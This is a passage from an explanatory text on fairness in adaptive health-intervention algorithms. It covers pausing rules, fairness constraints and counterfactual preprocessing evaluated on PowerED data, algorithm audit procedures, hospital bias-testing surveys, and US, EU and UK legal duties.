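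In a clinical trial, an ethics committee approves the plan before anyone enrols. Many trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a panel of independent experts that reviews the data as they come in. The board can usually recommend changing or stopping the trial, but the investigators or sponsor decide. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* mentions these boards as an established safeguard but does not discuss who may pause an algorithm.

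Safety boards usually compare a trial's treatment groups. Oralytics and MiWaves each had only one group, so a board would have needed results by demographic group to notice unequal harm. A board that met every six months could also have missed the whole MiWaves trial, which ran from March to May.

So someone closer to the trial needs the power to act first. In Oralytics, staff checked the number of prompts every day and contacted the engineers if it was too high or too low, according to Trella and colleagues. That works for software faults, but engineers should not be the only judges of whether their own algorithm is harming a group. Under one workable rule, any staff member on duty could switch the algorithm to its fallback, the principal investigator would have to tell the board within a day or two, and the board would advise on when to switch it back.

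During a pause of this kind, the programme continues and everybody gets prompts at even odds. This also produces good data on whether prompts harm the group in question. If there is already strong evidence of harm, the team should stop prompting that group altogether.

The trial protocol should contain these rules from the start, because an improvised change could undermine the results. Outside research, there may be no safety board, in which case the health service running the programme has to name the person who can switch the algorithm off.

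## Changing the algorithm to narrow a gap

A team that has paused its algorithm because of a gap between groups has to decide what to change before switching it back on. It can intervene at four points:

- the data, for instance by correcting the scores of a group that under-reports its pain;
- the features, by adding or removing facts about each person;
- the learning objective, by making the algorithm take the gap into account as well as the total reward;
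- the final decisions, by adjusting the probabilities the algorithm has calculated, as with the guaranteed minimum chance of a call that researchers have proposed for restless bandits.

If the gap comes from a faulty sensor or a badly chosen reward, the team should fix that first, because none of the methods below corrects a reward that measures the wrong thing. The evidence for these methods comes from simulations and reanalysis of stored data.

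### Putting a limit on the gap

Let V(π) be the average reward under a policy π, and F(π) the difference between two groups' average rewards. The team chooses the largest gap it will accept, ε, and the algorithm has to

maximise V(π), subject to F(π) ≤ ε

Here is the effect of different limits in the coaching example, where six messages a week go to one person from group A and one from group B, and the gap is the difference in minutes of walking gained:

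| Limit ε (min) | Messages to A | Messages to B | Gain for A (min) | Gain for B (min) | Total gain (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 5 | 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 30 | 4 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Raising ε allows more policies, so the best possible total rises or stays the same. From 45 minutes upwards, the limit has no effect.

Guo and colleagues trained policies under such a limit in their experiments on stored data. Their method weights the worse-off group's rewards by 1 + k and the better-off group's by 1 − k. It raises k while the gap is wider than ε and lowers k once the gap is within the limit.

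In the drug-use task, a limit of 0.03 reduced the gap by education from 0.086 to 0.033, while the average reward fell only from 0.526 to 0.521. In the exam-grade task, a limit of 0.07 reduced the gap from 0.138 to 0.049 without lowering the average reward. The average reward fell more with three education groups, from 0.515 to 0.488, while the widest gap fell from 0.102 to 0.055.

In 6 of the 15 main tests with two groups, the average gap ended up above the limit ε, in one case at 0.058 when the limit was 0.03. This can happen because the algorithm can only apply the limit to estimates from its training data, which can be wrong for new people.

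For the prescription reminders, the policy with a limit raised the estimated pick-up rate by 6 percentage points for both women and men, so women stayed 4 points ahead, as in the records. One option Guo and colleagues suggest is to set ε to the gap in the existing records. The group that is behind then has to gain at least as much as the other, but does not have to catch up.

### When a gap closes because one group loses

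An algorithm can also satisfy the limit by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other, which is known as levelling down. Guo and colleagues compared their method with an older one, RobinHood, which is designed to keep the gap within the limit with high probability. In the drug-use task, with the same limit of 0.03 on the gap by education, RobinHood's gap was 0.024. However, its average reward was only 0.137, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing, and both groups did worse than chance.

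The weights in Guo and colleagues' own method can have a similar effect. If k is above 1, the better-off group's rewards count negatively, so the algorithm scores higher when it serves that group badly. The researchers warn about this, and keeping k below 1 would prevent it.

Levelling down is hard to defend in health care, because taking a benefit away from one group does not make anyone in the other group healthier. But a loss to the better-served group is not levelling down if the other group gains from it. In the coaching example, lowering the limit from 45 to 0 moves messages from group A to group B, so group A walks 30 minutes less and group B walks 15 minutes more. Someone who gives priority to the worst off can accept that. There is also a case for temporarily withdrawing a service from everybody if the people running it would otherwise have little reason to fix it for the group it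 fails.

Whether a group has lost anything also depends on what its results are compared with. In the reminder data, women's pick-up rate was 1 point lower with the limit than without it, but 6 points higher than in the records.

A team can protect every group g by adding a floor to the objective:

V_g(π) ≥ V_g(π₀)

Here V_g is the group's average reward and π₀ is the current policy. Guo and colleagues suggest a different safeguard. They propose training policies with several values of ε, discarding any policy that another beats for both groups, and choosing the remaining policy with the smallest gap.

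### Removing a group's influence from the data

Limits on a gap apply to group averages, while counterfactual fairness applies to decisions about individuals. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to achieve counterfactual fairness by changing the data before the algorithm learns from them.

The researchers developed the method for PowerED, a trial of a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioid painkillers. Each week, an algorithm chose between a recorded call of less than 5 minutes, one of 5 to 10 minutes, and a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. The programme was meant to reduce opioid misuse while saving counsellors' time. They worried that if Hispanic patients under-report pain, the algorithm would give them fewer live calls.

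The method works like this:

1. Fit a model that predicts a patient's next pain scores and reward from the current scores, the type of call and the patient's group.
2. For the first week, estimate what the patient would have reported as a member of the other group, by adding the difference between the two groups' average scores.
3. For each later week, calculate how far the patient's actual score was above or below the model's prediction. Add this difference to the model's prediction for the other group, assuming the same calls so far.
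4. Replace the patient's recorded state with the pair of scores, one for each group.
5. Replace the reward with an average of the estimated rewards in the two groups, weighted by the groups' sizes.
6. Train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the new data.

Suppose Hispanic patients report an average pain score of 5 in the first week and other patients report an average of 6. A Hispanic patient who reports 5.5 would have reported 6.5 as a member of the other group, so the patient's new state is the pair (5.5, 6.5). A non-Hispanic patient who reports 6.5 gets the same pair, so the algorithm has to treat the two patients alike.

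Both then get a live call. The model predicts that the Hispanic patient will report 4.8 the next week, but the patient reports 5.2, which is 0.4 higher. If the prediction for the other group is 5.9, adding the same 0.4 gives 6.3, so the new state is (5.2, 6.3).

To do this, the programme needs each patient's ethnicity and must store the previous week's estimates. *PyCFRL*, a software library described in a 2025 paper of the same name, carries out these steps. When data are scarce, it can split them into five parts and correct each part with a model trained on the other four, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns.

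### Results for the opioid patients

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the records of 207 PowerED patients. The state consisted of weekly scores for pain and for how much pain interfered with life, and the reward was 7 minus a self-reported score for risky opioid use. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions, from 0 to 1, that would change if the patient's sensitive attribute changed. With more than two groups, the measure is the largest share for any pair of groups.

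They trained policies on 80% of the patients, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. The last column gives the policies' estimated total reward in the ethnicity analysis, with later weeks counting less.

| Policy | Unfairness by education | By age | By sex | By ethnicity | Estimated value (ethnicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all variables | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 56.87 |
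| Sensitive attribute deleted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 57.00 |
| New method | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 56.93 |
| Random choice of call | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 56.54 |

The policy that used all variables tended to favour patients who were younger, better educated, non-Hispanic or male. The new method had the lowest unfairness of the three personalised policies for every attribute, but deleting the attribute achieved most of the reduction by itself. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's algorithm did not use the sensitive attributes, so the policy without the attribute is the more appropriate comparison. About 2.5 of a patient's 12 decisions would have changed had their ethnicity been different, and the new method reduced this to about 1.9.

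Personalisation added little value. In the ethnicity analysis, the new method's value was only 0.7% higher than that of choosing calls at random, and the difference (0.39) was smaller than the standard deviation of the method's value across the ten splits (0.48). On these figures, choosing calls by lottery would be perfectly fair and almost as effective. However, the reward did not include counsellors' time, so the comparison leaves out one of the programme's two aims. A lottery with equal odds would result in live calls for a third of all decisions.

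The measure also gives every changed decision the same weight, whether the change helps or hurts. Switching a patient from a short recorded call to a longer one counts as much as taking away a live call.

### How far to trust the counterfactuals

Wang and colleagues' unfairness scores depend on a model fitted to the same small trial, because nobody can observe what a Hispanic patient would have reported if they had not been Hispanic. No patient has been treated under the new policy.

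The method also assumes that a patient's individual deviation is additive, meaning it would be the same number of points in either group. This would be wrong if one group reported only 80% of its pain. Suppose the average pain is really 6 in both groups, so this group reports an average of 4.8. The method adds 1.2 to every score in this group. A patient with a pain level of 9 reports 7.2 and gets a corrected score of 8.4, which is too low, while one with a level of 2 reports 1.6 and gets 2.8, which is too high.

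Zhang and colleagues replace this assumption with a weaker one. Their method matches ranks, so a patient whose score is higher than 90% of comparable patients in one group gets the score that is higher than 90% of comparable patients in the other. This would give the right answer in the example. They tested it on the same 207 patients, with 50 repetitions:

| Policy | Unfairness by education | By age | By sex | By ethnicity |
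|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute deleted | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Method from 2025 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Method from 2026 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For ethnicity, the 2025 method no longer did better than deletion. For sex, deletion did best, possibly because men and women reported similar pain, so a correction mostly added errors.

But the 2026 method had an advantage in this test, because Zhang and colleagues used its estimates of the counterfactuals to calculate the unfairness of every policy. The choice of model affects the measured unfairness. For the all-variables policy, unfairness by age was 0.59 in the first analysis and 0.35 in the second, although the patients were the same.

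Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers know the true counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues' method became fairer as the number of simulated patients grew from 100 to 2,000. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, where the additive assumption was false, the 2025 method was less fair and earned less reward than the new one. Both teams found that greater fairness usually meant somewhat less reward.

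A more basic objection is that the method removes real differences along with false ones. Suppose one group reports more pain because it has more pain, perhaps after years of worse treatment. The method could then assign the same state to a patient from that group with a score of 7 and a patient from the other group with a score of 6, so the first patient would get no more help than the second. This makes sense if the groups differ in how they answer the question, but not if they differ in need. A team that wants to prioritize the worst off would have to find out the reason for the difference before using the method.

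The definition also takes past decisions as given. If an earlier policy denied someone live calls for a month, the new policy only has to be fair from then on. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter version that would require the same decisions whatever calls the patient had received before, but it would reduce the best achievable reward.

### Letting the algorithm choose its features

Changing the features is simpler than correcting them, but a team often doesn't know in advance which ones cause a gap. The algorithm that Gajane and colleagues proposed for the veterans' pain programme learns which features to use while it treats patients:

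1. Thompson sampling picks one of six sets of features.
2. A second algorithm, LinUCB, uses those features to choose the type of session.
3. The reward from the session updates both algorithms.

The first algorithm needs a starting estimate of how much reward each set will earn, which clinicians' knowledge can inform. With a starting estimate of 0.33, fairly close to the true values of about 0.44, the algorithm picked the best set in 56% of the first 10,000 simulated sessions, compared with 46% when the estimate was 0.17.

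The results show that a realistic overall expectation speeds up learning. They do not show that clinicians can identify the better features, because all six sets had the same starting belief in each test.

The algorithm's goal gives equal weight to the average reward and the gap between men and women, so it can also favour levelling down. Suppose men, who are 87.5% of patients, have an average reward of 0.50, and women have 0.44. If a different set of features lowers the men's reward to 0.44 and leaves the women's unchanged, the average over all patients falls by 0.0525 but the gap falls by 0.06. An algorithm that scores each set by the average minus the gap would choose the second set, although it helps nobody. Equal weighting always has this flaw, because a loss for the better-off group lowers the overall average by less than it narrows the gap.

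Gajane and colleagues also note that the best features may change over time, which their method does not allow for. They suggest that future versions hand a decision to a human expert or a standard policy when the algorithm's choice seems unsafe or unfair. This safeguard acts on the final decision, so it can work with any set of features.

### Similar people, similar chances

The similarity rule of Xue and colleagues constrains the probabilities directly and needs no information about groups. It requires that

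|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for every pair of contexts x and x′, where p is the probability of an action. A small L forces the algorithm to treat people more alike, and if L is zero, everyone has the same chance.

Suppose a live call becomes worthwhile at a pain score of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary algorithm with no uncertainty about this threshold would give a call to every patient who scores 0.51 and to none who scores 0.49. If L is 4, the chances of a call at these two scores can differ by at most 8 percentage points. The algorithm then has to randomise calls for patients near the threshold, up to 0.25 on either side.

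Once L is fairly large, the average reward lost by randomising shrinks in proportion to 1/L², so doubling L cuts it to about a quarter. In tests that rewarded correct predictions on two datasets about income and employment, not health, raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on one and from 54.0% to 57.5% on the other.

The rule also slows learning when there are many features. With up to three features, the total reward lost while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, T. With eight, as in the pain programme, it can grow roughly with T^(6/7), so the average loss per decision falls very slowly.

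The rule gives individuals some protection against arbitrary differences in treatment, but its value depends on the definition of similarity. If one group under-reports pain, its members will have different scores from other patients in equal pain, and the rule allows the algorithm to treat them differently. Xue and colleagues say the measure of similarity can be adapted to the application, so a team could give less weight to a feature it distrusts.

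### Whether to use sensitive attributes as inputs

These methods differ in how they use sensitive attributes. Xue and colleagues' rule doesn't need them. Gajane and colleagues use gender only to measure the gap. Guo and colleagues include the attribute in the context, so their policies can treat men and women differently. Wang and colleagues need the attribute for every decision in order to remove its influence.

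The main argument for using a sensitive attribute as an input is that it can help the algorithm fit its policy to a minority. In the earlier example, an algorithm without data on gender withheld long therapist sessions from women because the sessions did not help men enough. Deleting the attribute can hide such a difference while the decisions still depend on the attribute, as the PowerED results for ethnicity suggest.

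One argument against using sex or ethnicity to decide care is that it can turn a group average into a stereotype. Even if long sessions help women more on average, some women will gain nothing from them and some men will gain a lot. The race term in the kidney equations shows the possible harm, because it delayed when Black patients began to accrue waiting time for a transplant. A rule that openly gives two otherwise identical patients different care because of their sex or ethnicity could also easily be challenged in law as discrimination, even if its purpose is to help the minority.

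The PowerED data provide little evidence of a benefit to weigh against these risks. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, using the sensitive attribute did not raise a policy's estimated value for any of the four attributes. For ethnicity, the value was 57.26 with the attribute and 57.36 without it. Wang and colleagues found slightly higher values when policies used education, age or sex, but not ethnicity. In their simulations, which had more data and clear differences between groups, using all variables gave the highest value. These values are averages over all patients, so they could hide a gain for a small group.

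The case for using a sensitive attribute is strongest when there is good reason to expect a group to respond differently and enough data to estimate the difference. Data from a few dozen members of a minority will seldom be enough. Even when both conditions are met, a team should first look for the cause of the difference. For example, skin tone is a better input than ethnicity for correcting an oximeter, and an algorithm that has data on people's working hours can stop waking night workers without any data on their income.

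## Independent audits and legal duties

The methods for narrowing a gap only help if the team that built the algorithm looks for one and is willing to change its work. Outside audits and legal duties are meant for teams that don't look or aren't willing to make changes.

Researchers have proposed several audit procedures for health algorithms, most of them designed for fixed prediction systems. Of the three best known, one starts with the ways a system could fail, another with the outcome it predicts, and the third with the data behind it.

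### Looking for ways to fail

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapt a method that engineers use to anticipate breakdowns. The auditor can be the developer or the hospital, and ideally the two work together. The audit has five steps:

1. Scoping: write down what the system is for, which patients it should serve and what it should improve. List any outcomes so bad that they must never happen.
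2. Mapping: draw the system and the clinical work around it, and list how each part could go wrong. Rank the failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to notice in time.
3. Collecting: gather the data, the model or a way to query it, and all earlier evaluations.
4. Testing: look for what the system's mistakes have in common, compare its performance across groups, and feed it cases chosen to make it fail.
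5. Reflection: decide what to do. Developers can retrain the model or move its alarm threshold, while a hospital can add human checks, stop using the system for some patients or withdraw it. The auditor then writes a report and plans the next audit.

Liu and colleagues' main example is a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It was wrong in 2.5% of all cases but in 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints. Such cases must have made up at most 5% of the total, since a larger share would have pushed the overall error rate above 2.5%. The auditors noticed the pattern while reviewing individual errors, and only then labelled every abnormal hip to measure it. Liu and colleagues treat group comparisons as a way to find possible problems, which must then be confirmed in a large enough sample.

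The first two steps work just as well for an algorithm that changes every week. Testing is harder, because there is no right answer against which to check a decision not to send a prompt, and the policy soon changes. The most useful idea for adaptive systems is probably the "hard stop", a minimum level of performance agreed in advance. If the system falls below that level, staff take it out of use immediately, however many times it has updated since the audit.

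### Comparing the intended target with the actual one

Some of the researchers who exposed the cost-based risk score later wrote *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a manual for organisations that want to check their own algorithms. It sets out four steps: make an inventory of algorithms, screen them for bias, retrain or drop the biased ones, and set up structures to prevent a recurrence.

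For the inventory, someone interviews clinicians, managers and engineers about the tools they use, and a senior executive becomes responsible for keeping the list current. The playbook defines an algorithm as any quantitative information presented to a decision-maker. This includes simple scores that staff add up by hand but, read literally, excludes a phone app that sends prompts with no decision-maker involved. An organisation with adaptive programmes should still list them.

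Screening starts with two questions: what should the algorithm predict, and what does it predict? These are some of the mismatches the researchers found in their work with hospitals, insurers and others:

| Purpose | What it should predict | What it predicts | How this can disadvantage a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | Partly how many resources the patient will use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts, depending on race and insurance |
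| Clinic scheduling | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some people face more barriers to getting there |
| Discharge planning | Being unable to live at home without help | Physical mobility | Limited mobility is a bigger problem for people with little money |
| Preventive care | The start of a disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | The chance of getting a code depends on the doctor and the insurance |

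The auditor then ranks patients by score and plots the intended outcome separately for each group. If patients from different groups have the same score but different needs, the algorithm is biased by the playbook's definition. Which mistakes matter most depends on the decision. In triage, a patient may die if an emergency is missed, while an unnecessary quick assessment does little harm, so the auditor should look mainly at missed emergencies in each group.

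When the data can't support a better target, the playbook suggests collecting more data. One of the group's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. An algorithm trained on all patients would have treated anyone without a blood test as healthy. The partner instead trained its algorithm only on people who had been tested, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people at highest risk. Early results suggested these people were disproportionately patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

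This procedure suits adaptive algorithms because the reward usually stays the same while the policy changes. Someone who noticed in March that MiWaves rewards check-ins rather than lower cannabis use would still have been right in May. The graph needs adapting, however, because a prompt-sending algorithm has no risk score. An auditor can instead sort decisions by the probability of a prompt and check whether, at the same probability, a prompt improves health equally in each group.

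### Checking the data

The third procedure concerns datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project with more than 350 contributors from 58 countries. After three rounds of online voting, 26 people met to settle the wording, and each item needed 70% of their votes. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), 18 of the recommendations cover what dataset builders should document. The other 11 are for people who use the data to develop or test a product.

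An auditor who follows this approach examines where the data came from, who is missing from it, and whose records are more often incomplete or wrong. Merging small groups into "other" can hide them, and patients who fit none of the categories on a form can be left out of the data. The auditor then asks whether the developers tested the product on the relevant groups. Alderman and colleagues say the choice of groups depends on the context, since a skin cancer detector and a walking app would call for different ones. They intend the recommendations to prompt questions, and they warn against using them as a checklist.

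A single description is enough for a dataset collected once, but an adaptive algorithm's dataset keeps changing. If night workers leave a programme in the third week, a description from the first week will give the wrong impression of who is in the data. The team would have to regenerate the description automatically, perhaps with each policy update.

### An audit of a prompt-sending app

An auditor might use the medical algorithmic audit to check a hypothetical app that prompts adults with high blood pressure to walk more and updates its policy every night. The auditor would talk to users and engineers, list possible failures, and score each from 1 to 4, where 4 means very severe, very frequent or very hard to notice.

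| Failure | Who is most at risk | Severity | Frequency | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts wake people up | Night workers | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| The reward misses walks by people who read prompts without opening the app | People with little mobile data | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| The phone loses data, so prompts go out at fixed odds | People with old phones | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| A prompt leads to a fall on an icy path | Older people | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

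The product helps the auditor decide what to examine first, but Liu and colleagues stress that it does not measure safety. For example, the broken hip in the last row is the worst outcome in the table but has the lowest product because it is rare. It therefore belongs on the list of things that must never happen, with a fixed rule that the algorithm cannot override and that blocks prompts in icy weather.

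The auditor uses the saved probabilities to estimate how the effect of prompts differs between night workers and people who work other hours. There may be too few night workers for a clear answer, so the auditor also phones some of them. To test for the second failure, the auditor compares step counts with the reward among people who rarely open the app.

To test difficult cases, the auditor next invents two users who are identical except that one misses every morning check-in, and runs both through the policies saved on days 1, 10, 20 and 30. This shows whether the missing data changed the prompts, and when. The auditor then runs a copy of the algorithm on simulated night workers for whom prompts are harmful, as a careful team would have done before launch. This second test covers policies the algorithm has not yet produced, as well as those that people encountered.

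That second test is the main change an adaptive system requires. The auditor has to approve the reward, the update rule and the limits on the probabilities, and sample the daily policies to check that they behave as expected. Nightly updates within those limits then need no new audit, but the system needs one if the reward or the limits change, if it moves to a new population, or if the live monitoring raises an alarm.

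### What outside auditors need and seldom get

Liu and colleagues want auditors to have the system's predictions and test data that includes correct answers, demographic details and information about how the hospital produced the data. Auditors can rarely see a model's code because developers regard it as a trade secret, but Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit of seeing it by submitting new cases and checking the outputs.

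That is less true of adaptive algorithms, because an auditor who queries today's policy learns nothing about last month's. The auditor also needs the log of past decisions, which a contract or court order can't provide if nobody kept it.

Demographic data are often missing too, sometimes because an organisation has chosen not to collect them, as ARMMAN did with caste and religion. The playbook advises organisations to reverse such a choice if they can, since they can't reduce a disparity they can't measure. As a substitute, it suggests estimating race from surnames and addresses. These estimates work better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals, and they add the errors described earlier for inferred groups.

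It is also unclear who should conduct audits, a question Liu and colleagues leave open. An audit needs clinical, statistical and software skills that medical training doesn't combine. Hiring an external auditor costs money, and the auditor needs permission to do the work, but internal auditors have an incentive not to find problems.

### How many hospitals test their algorithms

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses an annual survey of US hospitals and reports that 71% had predictive AI built into their patient record system in 2024. The survey asked the hospitals with predictive AI (1,696 in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024) what share of their models had been evaluated on local data.

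| Hospitals that tested all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |
| For bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |
| For bias, members of hospital groups | 46% | 62% |
| For bias, government-owned hospitals | 35% | 43% |
| For bias, for-profit hospitals | 85% | 83% |

Another 17% tested some or a few of their models for bias in 2024, and 21% of respondents didn't know. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also counted hospitals whose models run outside the record system, and 53% of this wider group of 1,752 hospitals tested most or all models for bias. A third did not consistently test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor models after launch.

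The gap in bias testing between independent hospitals and members of hospital groups almost doubled in a year, from 16 to 31 percentage points. Money also seems to matter, as hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test locally in 2023, Healthcare Dive reports. Paige Nong, who led the study behind that report, says in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) that hospitals with few resources tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which may suit a population very different from their own patients.

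However, fewer independent hospitals use algorithms. In 2024, 37% of them had predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in groups. Combined with the rates of bias testing, these figures imply that about 26% of all independent hospitals and 33% of all hospitals in groups had predictive AI but did not report testing most of their models for bias. Largely unchecked algorithms are therefore at least as common in the better-resourced hospitals, because more of those hospitals use predictive AI.

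These figures probably overstate how much useful testing hospitals do. One person answered for each hospital, about half of hospitals did not respond, and the survey gave equal false alarm rates across groups as its example of a bias test. A hospital could run such a test on the cost score, with high cost as the correct answer, and miss the problem. Hospitals also tested models for billing and outpatient follow-up less often than those for clinical care, perhaps because they seem less risky, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. But the cost score was used to choose outpatients who needed extra care.

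Hospital use of AI is now growing faster than anyone can gain experience testing it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. None of these surveys covers algorithms that keep learning, so nobody knows how many hospitals use them or how many audit them.

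### The US rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that get federal money, which includes almost every hospital. The 2024 regulation under this law, available from GovInfo, has a section on "patient care decision support tools", numbered 92.210. It has three parts:

- Covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of such tools.
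- They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
- For each tool they find, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect in May 2025. The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including paper triage flowcharts, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains. What counts as reasonable depends partly on an organisation's size and resources, so a rural clinic does not have to do as much as a university hospital.

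The duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, which are a poor guide to bias. An app with MiWaves' three context variables would not trigger the duty, no matter what gaps it produced between groups. A hospital would have had to list the cost score, but only because the score used age and sex, which had nothing to do with its flaw. The general ban in the first part applies in both cases, but it doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

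A federal court has struck down other parts of the regulation, which extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 is not on the list of affected provisions that the Federal Register (2026) published in June.

### Federal policy on unequal results

US law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected characteristic and applying a neutral rule that harms one group more without good reason. Lawyers call the second "disparate impact". Most of the gaps described so far, if they are unlawful at all, would count as disparate impact.

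Federal enforcement against disparate impact has weakened. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it government policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin in federally funded programmes. That change did not affect the health department's separate regulations, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But private individuals have not been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since 2001, so the health department's regulations depend on an agency willing to enforce them. Courts have disagreed about whether patients can bring such claims under Section 1557.

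States can go further, as California did with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The law applies to health insurers that use algorithms to decide whether care is necessary, the practice at issue in the lawsuits against insurers. The tool must account for the individual patient's circumstances, not rely only on group data, and not discriminate. The insurer must review the tool's performance periodically, and state regulators can inspect it. Only a qualified clinician may deny care on medical grounds.

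### Approving changes in advance

Section 1557 applies to hospitals and other users, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the manufacturers of medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so an algorithm that updates itself every night could not operate under this rule.

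Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The agency's guidance on AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, describes three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether they apply to all users or only some.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and the way users get the update.
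3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If the manufacturer keeps to the plan, it can make the changes without asking permission again. For the walking app, a plan might allow nightly updates of the estimates but keep the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. It might also require a return to fixed odds if the benefit to any listed group turned negative. A change of reward would fall outside this plan.

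Approving a plan for testing updates suits an adaptive algorithm much better than approving a single version. But a team can only specify tests for groups it has thought of. If the plan omits night workers, for example, every update can pass even if those workers are losing sleep.

### The EU and the UK

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, AI that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to health services, and AI used for emergency triage or health insurance pricing.

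Providers of these systems have to examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, keep automatic logs and arrange human oversight. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which is the feedback loop described earlier. Under Article 43, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment, much as with the FDA's plans.

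Article 10 addresses the shortage of demographic data by letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from third parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected. The deletion requirement is a problem for adaptive algorithms, which could develop a new bias after the data have been deleted.

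The Act's duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and letting more organisations use sensitive data to check for bias. A month later it proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Providers therefore have to check which of these changes have become law before relying on either timetable.

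The UK has no equivalent act, but under its Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public bodies, including those in the health service, must also consider equality in their work. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the *Bridges* case that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. A hospital that buys an algorithm it isn't allowed to test could face the same objection.

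British data protection law also allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, as long as they don't use the data to make decisions about particular people. This matches the advice to store such data where the algorithm can't use them.

### Wellness apps and research trials

Many adaptive health programmes fall outside the device rules. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. An app that tells healthy adults to walk more is not a medical device, but the same algorithm might be one if its maker claimed it treats diabetes. A wellness company that takes no federal money is usually outside Section 1557 as well. Consumer protection law still forbids the company to deceive its customers, but doesn't require it to check whether the app works equally well for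 all of them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a lifestyle app that isn't a medical device will seldom count as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A separate exemption applies to work done before a product goes on the market, but it doesn't cover testing the product on people in real-world conditions.

Research trials in the US are a mixed case. The Section 1557 regulation counts clinical research as a health activity, so a federally funded trial can fall under it, though it's debatable whether choosing the time of a prompt supports a "clinical decision". The more important check is usually the ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board. For federally funded research, the board has to establish that:

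- the researchers have minimised the risks, and the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits;
- the selection of participants is equitable;
- the plan includes monitoring of the data for safety where appropriate.

Equitable selection concerns only who enters the trial. A board can also ask how the algorithm treats participants afterwards, as part of its review of risks, but no rule requires a comparison between groups. Under the regulations, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. They are therefore not responsible for considering whether a trial's algorithm might later disadvantage a large number of users.

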